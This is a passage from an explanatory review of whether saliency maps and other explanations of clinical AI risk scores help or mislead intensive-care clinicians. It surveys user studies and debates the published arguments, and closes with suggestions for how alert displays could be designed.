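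Clinicians can also mistake a measurement's importance to the model for a cause of the patient's risk. In the toy model, slowing the heart from 120 to 80 beats/min would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 10%. But the heart may be beating fast to make up for poor circulation, and a drug that slows it could make the patient worse while lowering the predicted risk.

Finally, a sensible map can make a wrong prediction more convincing. If the patient had a seizure just before the blood sample, the muscle activity could have briefly raised both lactate and heart rate. The model has no input for seizures, so its 40% prediction would be too high. An accurate map would mark lactate and heart rate, as a doctor would expect if the patient's circulation were failing. Correcting the map would remove the potassium error, but the model still wouldn't account for the seizure, and a doctor might still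 be tempted to treat the heart rate.

### Heatmaps that pointed to the wrong part of an X-ray

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine short cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. In six of the cases they also saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heatmap with each prediction.

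Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. These are the changes in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or helped moderately.

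One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in the University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told the magazine The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

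The heatmaps in this experiment were of images, not time series, and the known fault was in the model. The potassium case is the reverse, with a sound prediction and a bad map. The experiment's heatmaps gave clinicians a reason to distrust the model, but most of the loss in accuracy happened anyway. The experiment also doesn't show that the heatmaps caused misplaced trust, because the wrong predictions alone lowered accuracy at least as much.

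Other studies of medical images look more favourable. In the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, diagnosis improved in 23 of 34 studies and didn't change significantly in four. But most of these studies compared clinicians before and after they received the AI's help, so the prediction itself could account for much of the gain.

### Intensive-care doctors and sepsis treatment

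Experiments in intensive care have mostly used treatment advice instead of risk scores. The AI Clinician, a system trained on MIMIC records, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, so researchers measure how much the advice changes what doctors do.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors. The doctors saw some patients' records alone, some with the doses other doctors had given, some with the AI's suggestion, and some with the suggestion and a list of five important variables. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with the record alone, and by 85 ml per hour when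 the list was added. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the list.

The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups, and the list ranked the variables on which a patient came closest to the group's average. This could mislead doctors, because in a group with an average potassium of 4.2, a potassium of 4.2 would rank near the top whether or not it affected the dose. Several doctors commented that the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible. However, the list wasn't a time-series map, and nobody had established whether it was faulty.

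In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied 24 intensive-care clinicians who thought aloud while treating four patients. Each clinician treated one patient without the AI, one with its written recommendation, one with a chart of the five most important variables by Shapley value, and one with a ranking of alternative treatments. The chart raised confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with the text alone, but it didn't make the clinicians more likely to follow the advice. They chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions and 33% of the time when they hadn't seen it, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions in each condition.

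Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, because the conditions always came in the same order. The chart covered a single time step, although trend lines for the raw measurements appeared beside it. It also didn't explain the recommendation itself, but a separate model that predicted which of the 750 groups a patient belonged to. Sivaraman and colleagues chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with common practice, but they didn't deliberately make the chart wrong.

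The clinicians' comments are more relevant to the potassium case than the averages are. One clinician had assumed that the recommendation depended on central venous pressure, was surprised to see blood urea on the chart, and described the extra mental effort of guessing where the recommendation came from. Another couldn't see why low urea would favour fluids over vasopressors and went against the AI. So an unexpected variable can distract doctors or lead them to reject advice that may be right.

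*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. A fictional AI recommended doses, some of them deliberately dangerous, and its screen showed four explanations at once: a list of important variables, similar past cases, the predicted effect on mortality, and how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. None was a time-series map. The research team invented the explanations to go with the advice.

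Doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. The explanations received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that doctors ignored the explanations when they needed them, because the study was too small to detect such a difference and the 25% increase isn't far from the 37% increase for the whole screen.

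*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors in the same simulation. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the unsafe doses were extreme, and a slightly high potassium is much harder to recognise as a distraction. The doctors also didn't look at the patient's chart or monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

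### Correct alerts with the wrong reasons

More recent work is more relevant to risk scores and saliency maps. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) gave 17 clinicians two displays of a sepsis risk score. One was a fixed summary of important variables with a written interpretation, and the other let clinicians query the model interactively. Clinicians saw three predictions with each display, one of which was deliberately wrong.

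Clinicians moved towards the prediction whether it was right or wrong. Eleven of the 17 resisted the wrong prediction with the fixed summary, and eight did with the interactive display. The difference came entirely from the ten clinicians with less intensive-care experience, five of whom resisted with the summary and two with the interactive display. Six of the seven experienced clinicians resisted with both. A difference of three people is only a hint, but HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes larger research on skin disease in which the benefits and risks of explanations also varied with expertise.

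In these experiments the prediction or advice was wrong. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) instead examined correct alerts whose explanations might be wrong. Fourteen intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia saw two correct predictions that a patient would deteriorate. For each prediction, two explanation methods each listed three factors. For one patient, one list put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top, and the other omitted it.

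The discrepancy didn't worry most of the clinicians as long as the prediction was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But the clinicians were being interviewed rather than making treatment decisions, and they could see that the lists disagreed, whereas a doctor on a ward would see only one. The list without the triggering sign may also have been faithful to the model, because the model predicts hours ahead and could have used other signs.

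The survey *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* showed 206 clinicians three time-series displays of Shapley values for the risk of needing a breathing tube, calculated from ten variables over seven hours. They rated a heatmap the most useful. The survey measured comprehension and preference but didn't test what happens when the map is wrong.

| Study | Time-series map? | Known or deliberate fault |
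|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | No, chest X-ray heatmap | Biased model |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | No, list of five variables | None |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | No, chart for one time step | None |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | No, four invented explanations | Unsafe advice |
| Rahman | No, lists of three factors | Some lists missed or misranked the triggering sign |
| *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* | Yes | None |

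No published trial appears to have given clinicians a time-series map known to over-weight a time step, so it is an inference that such a map would lead a doctor to investigate potassium. The clinician who puzzled over blood urea and the general tendency to follow wrong predictions support this inference, but the variable list's negligible effect on doses counts against it. A striped map is probably more likely to change which test a doctor orders first than the patient's final treatment, because the test results arrive in between.

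A direct trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could show clinicians the same records and correct alerts, with an accurate map, a striped map or no map, and note which problem they investigate first. Half the records should have a normal potassium and half a slightly high one.

### Can a map justify a decision about one patient?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide trust or transparency for decisions about individual patients. In the constructed case, the doctor wants to know whether to believe the 40%. The map can help only if the doctor can tell a good map from a bad one. But the doctor doesn't know what the model computed, and can only judge whether the red cells make medical sense. They make sense in the seizure case, where the prediction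 is wrong, and they could look odd when the prediction is right. So the doctor still relies on intuition, and the map makes that intuition seem better founded than it is.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend thorough validation, both in the hospital that built the model and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations. They still see some uses for explanation methods. A developer who looks at hundreds of maps can find a pattern that a doctor looking at one patient's map can't see.

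Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this objection applies mostly to images. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so when a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. A variable in a health record has a clear meaning, so if a map singles out body mass index and glucose, a clinician may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible. A clinician might also distrust a prediction because the map shows a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

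The reply is right about the difference between pixels and laboratory values, but that difference doesn't solve the problem in the potassium case, because a doctor who knows exactly what potassium is still can't tell whether the model used it. When the map wrongly highlights potassium, knowing what the value means helps the doctor spot the error if the result is a normal 4.2, but makes the error more convincing if it is a high 5.4. A cell in a time series is also harder to interpret than a single glucose value, since it may hold a copy of an old result or form part of a trend. If a map wrongly leaves a worrying result white, a doctor who follows the advice to distrust the prediction could reject a correct alert.

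Cinà and colleagues argue more convincingly that explanations can help with monitoring. Doctors who repeatedly see potassium marked as important in patients with normal levels can report it, and their combined reports can reveal a fault that no single map would. Cinà and colleagues also point out that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before a trial, and that a hospital can use both explanations and validation. They recommend training users to reduce the risk of misreading explanations, and note that significance tests remain in use even though researchers often misuse p-values.

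Validation might show that 90% of a model's alerts are correct, but the doctor still can't know from that whether the alert for this patient is one of the wrong 10%. A map might help by prompting the doctor to ask, for example, whether the lactate sample was taken just after a seizure. A reasonable rule is that a red cell can justify checking a measurement but not starting treatment. The doctor can repeat a potassium test because of the map, but should treat the potassium only if the result would call for treatment without the map.

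### What clinicians say they want

In Rahman's interviews, ten of the 14 clinicians asked for information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, instead of isolated routine values. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses included. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or how it might be biased. Twelve linked their trust in a tool to whether it agreed with their own view of the patient.

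That last preference conflicts with a main use of a faithful map, exposing odd reasoning such as a model's reliance on norepinephrine. *TRIAGE* (2026), which presents a system that writes out its reasoning about a patient's risk, raises a different objection, that saliency scores identify the measurements but clinicians must still work out the physiology that connects them. A written account could explain those connections, but it could also give a convincing but false explanation of the role of potassium.

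Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of how it affects them. In both studies by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to their behaviour, whether that was following the advice or looking at the explanation. Ratings of correctness can be unreliable too. When two clinicians rated the correctness of 120 rationales for *TRIAGE*, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because one of them gave the top mark to 87.5% of them.

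### What to put on the screen

Raw values should appear beside the map or inside its cells, so that a doctor who sees "4.2" in a red cell can tell that something is odd. One reason to show them on the same screen is that the doctors in the simulation didn't return to the chart or monitor after unsafe advice. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports a related benefit for chest X-rays, where readers can compare the explanation with the image. Neither study compared maps with and without raw values, and the values would help less with a potassium of 5.4.

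The case for grouping related variables rests on arithmetic, and no experiment has shown that it improves treatment decisions. The four specialists who preferred named concepts to individual map cells may have been responding mainly to the labels. The choice of groups also matters. A bar for "circulation" that combines lactate and heart rate would leave potassium out, while a bar for "blood tests" would combine lactate with potassium and hide the error.

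Marking filled-in cells also lacks direct evidence from clinicians, but it takes little work. A pale or hatched cell showing the sampling time would keep a doctor from mistaking a carried-forward lactate for a new result.

A display should separate uncertainty about the prediction from uncertainty about the map. The clinicians in Rahman's interviews asked about uncertainty in the prediction. Rahman cites earlier work in which confidence scores helped people trust an AI more when it was more certain. Sivaraman and colleagues warn, however, that showing uncertainty doesn't work in every setting. None of the experiments described here tested a display with a range of scores for each cell.

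Leaving out the map is a serious option. In the experiment on sepsis doses, the list of variables did not measurably change what doctors prescribed. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues) found that risk predictions without explanations made clinicians' prognoses more accurate, although they didn't change key decisions about palliative care referral and planning for future care. Absolute risks helped more than risks given only relative to a reference. For the constructed patient, the alert could show the 40% risk and the recent trends in lactate, heart rate and potassium. The doctor might still investigate the potassium, but no map would falsely indicate that it had caused the alert.

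A hospital could also hide the map until a doctor asks for it, which would suit clinicians who want explanations to be optional. But a clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said of a score that matched their own impression, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation." A doctor who already suspected failing circulation would accept the 40% after the seizure without opening the map. An alert that prompted the doctor to consider whether anything else could explain the lactate would be better at catching that error.
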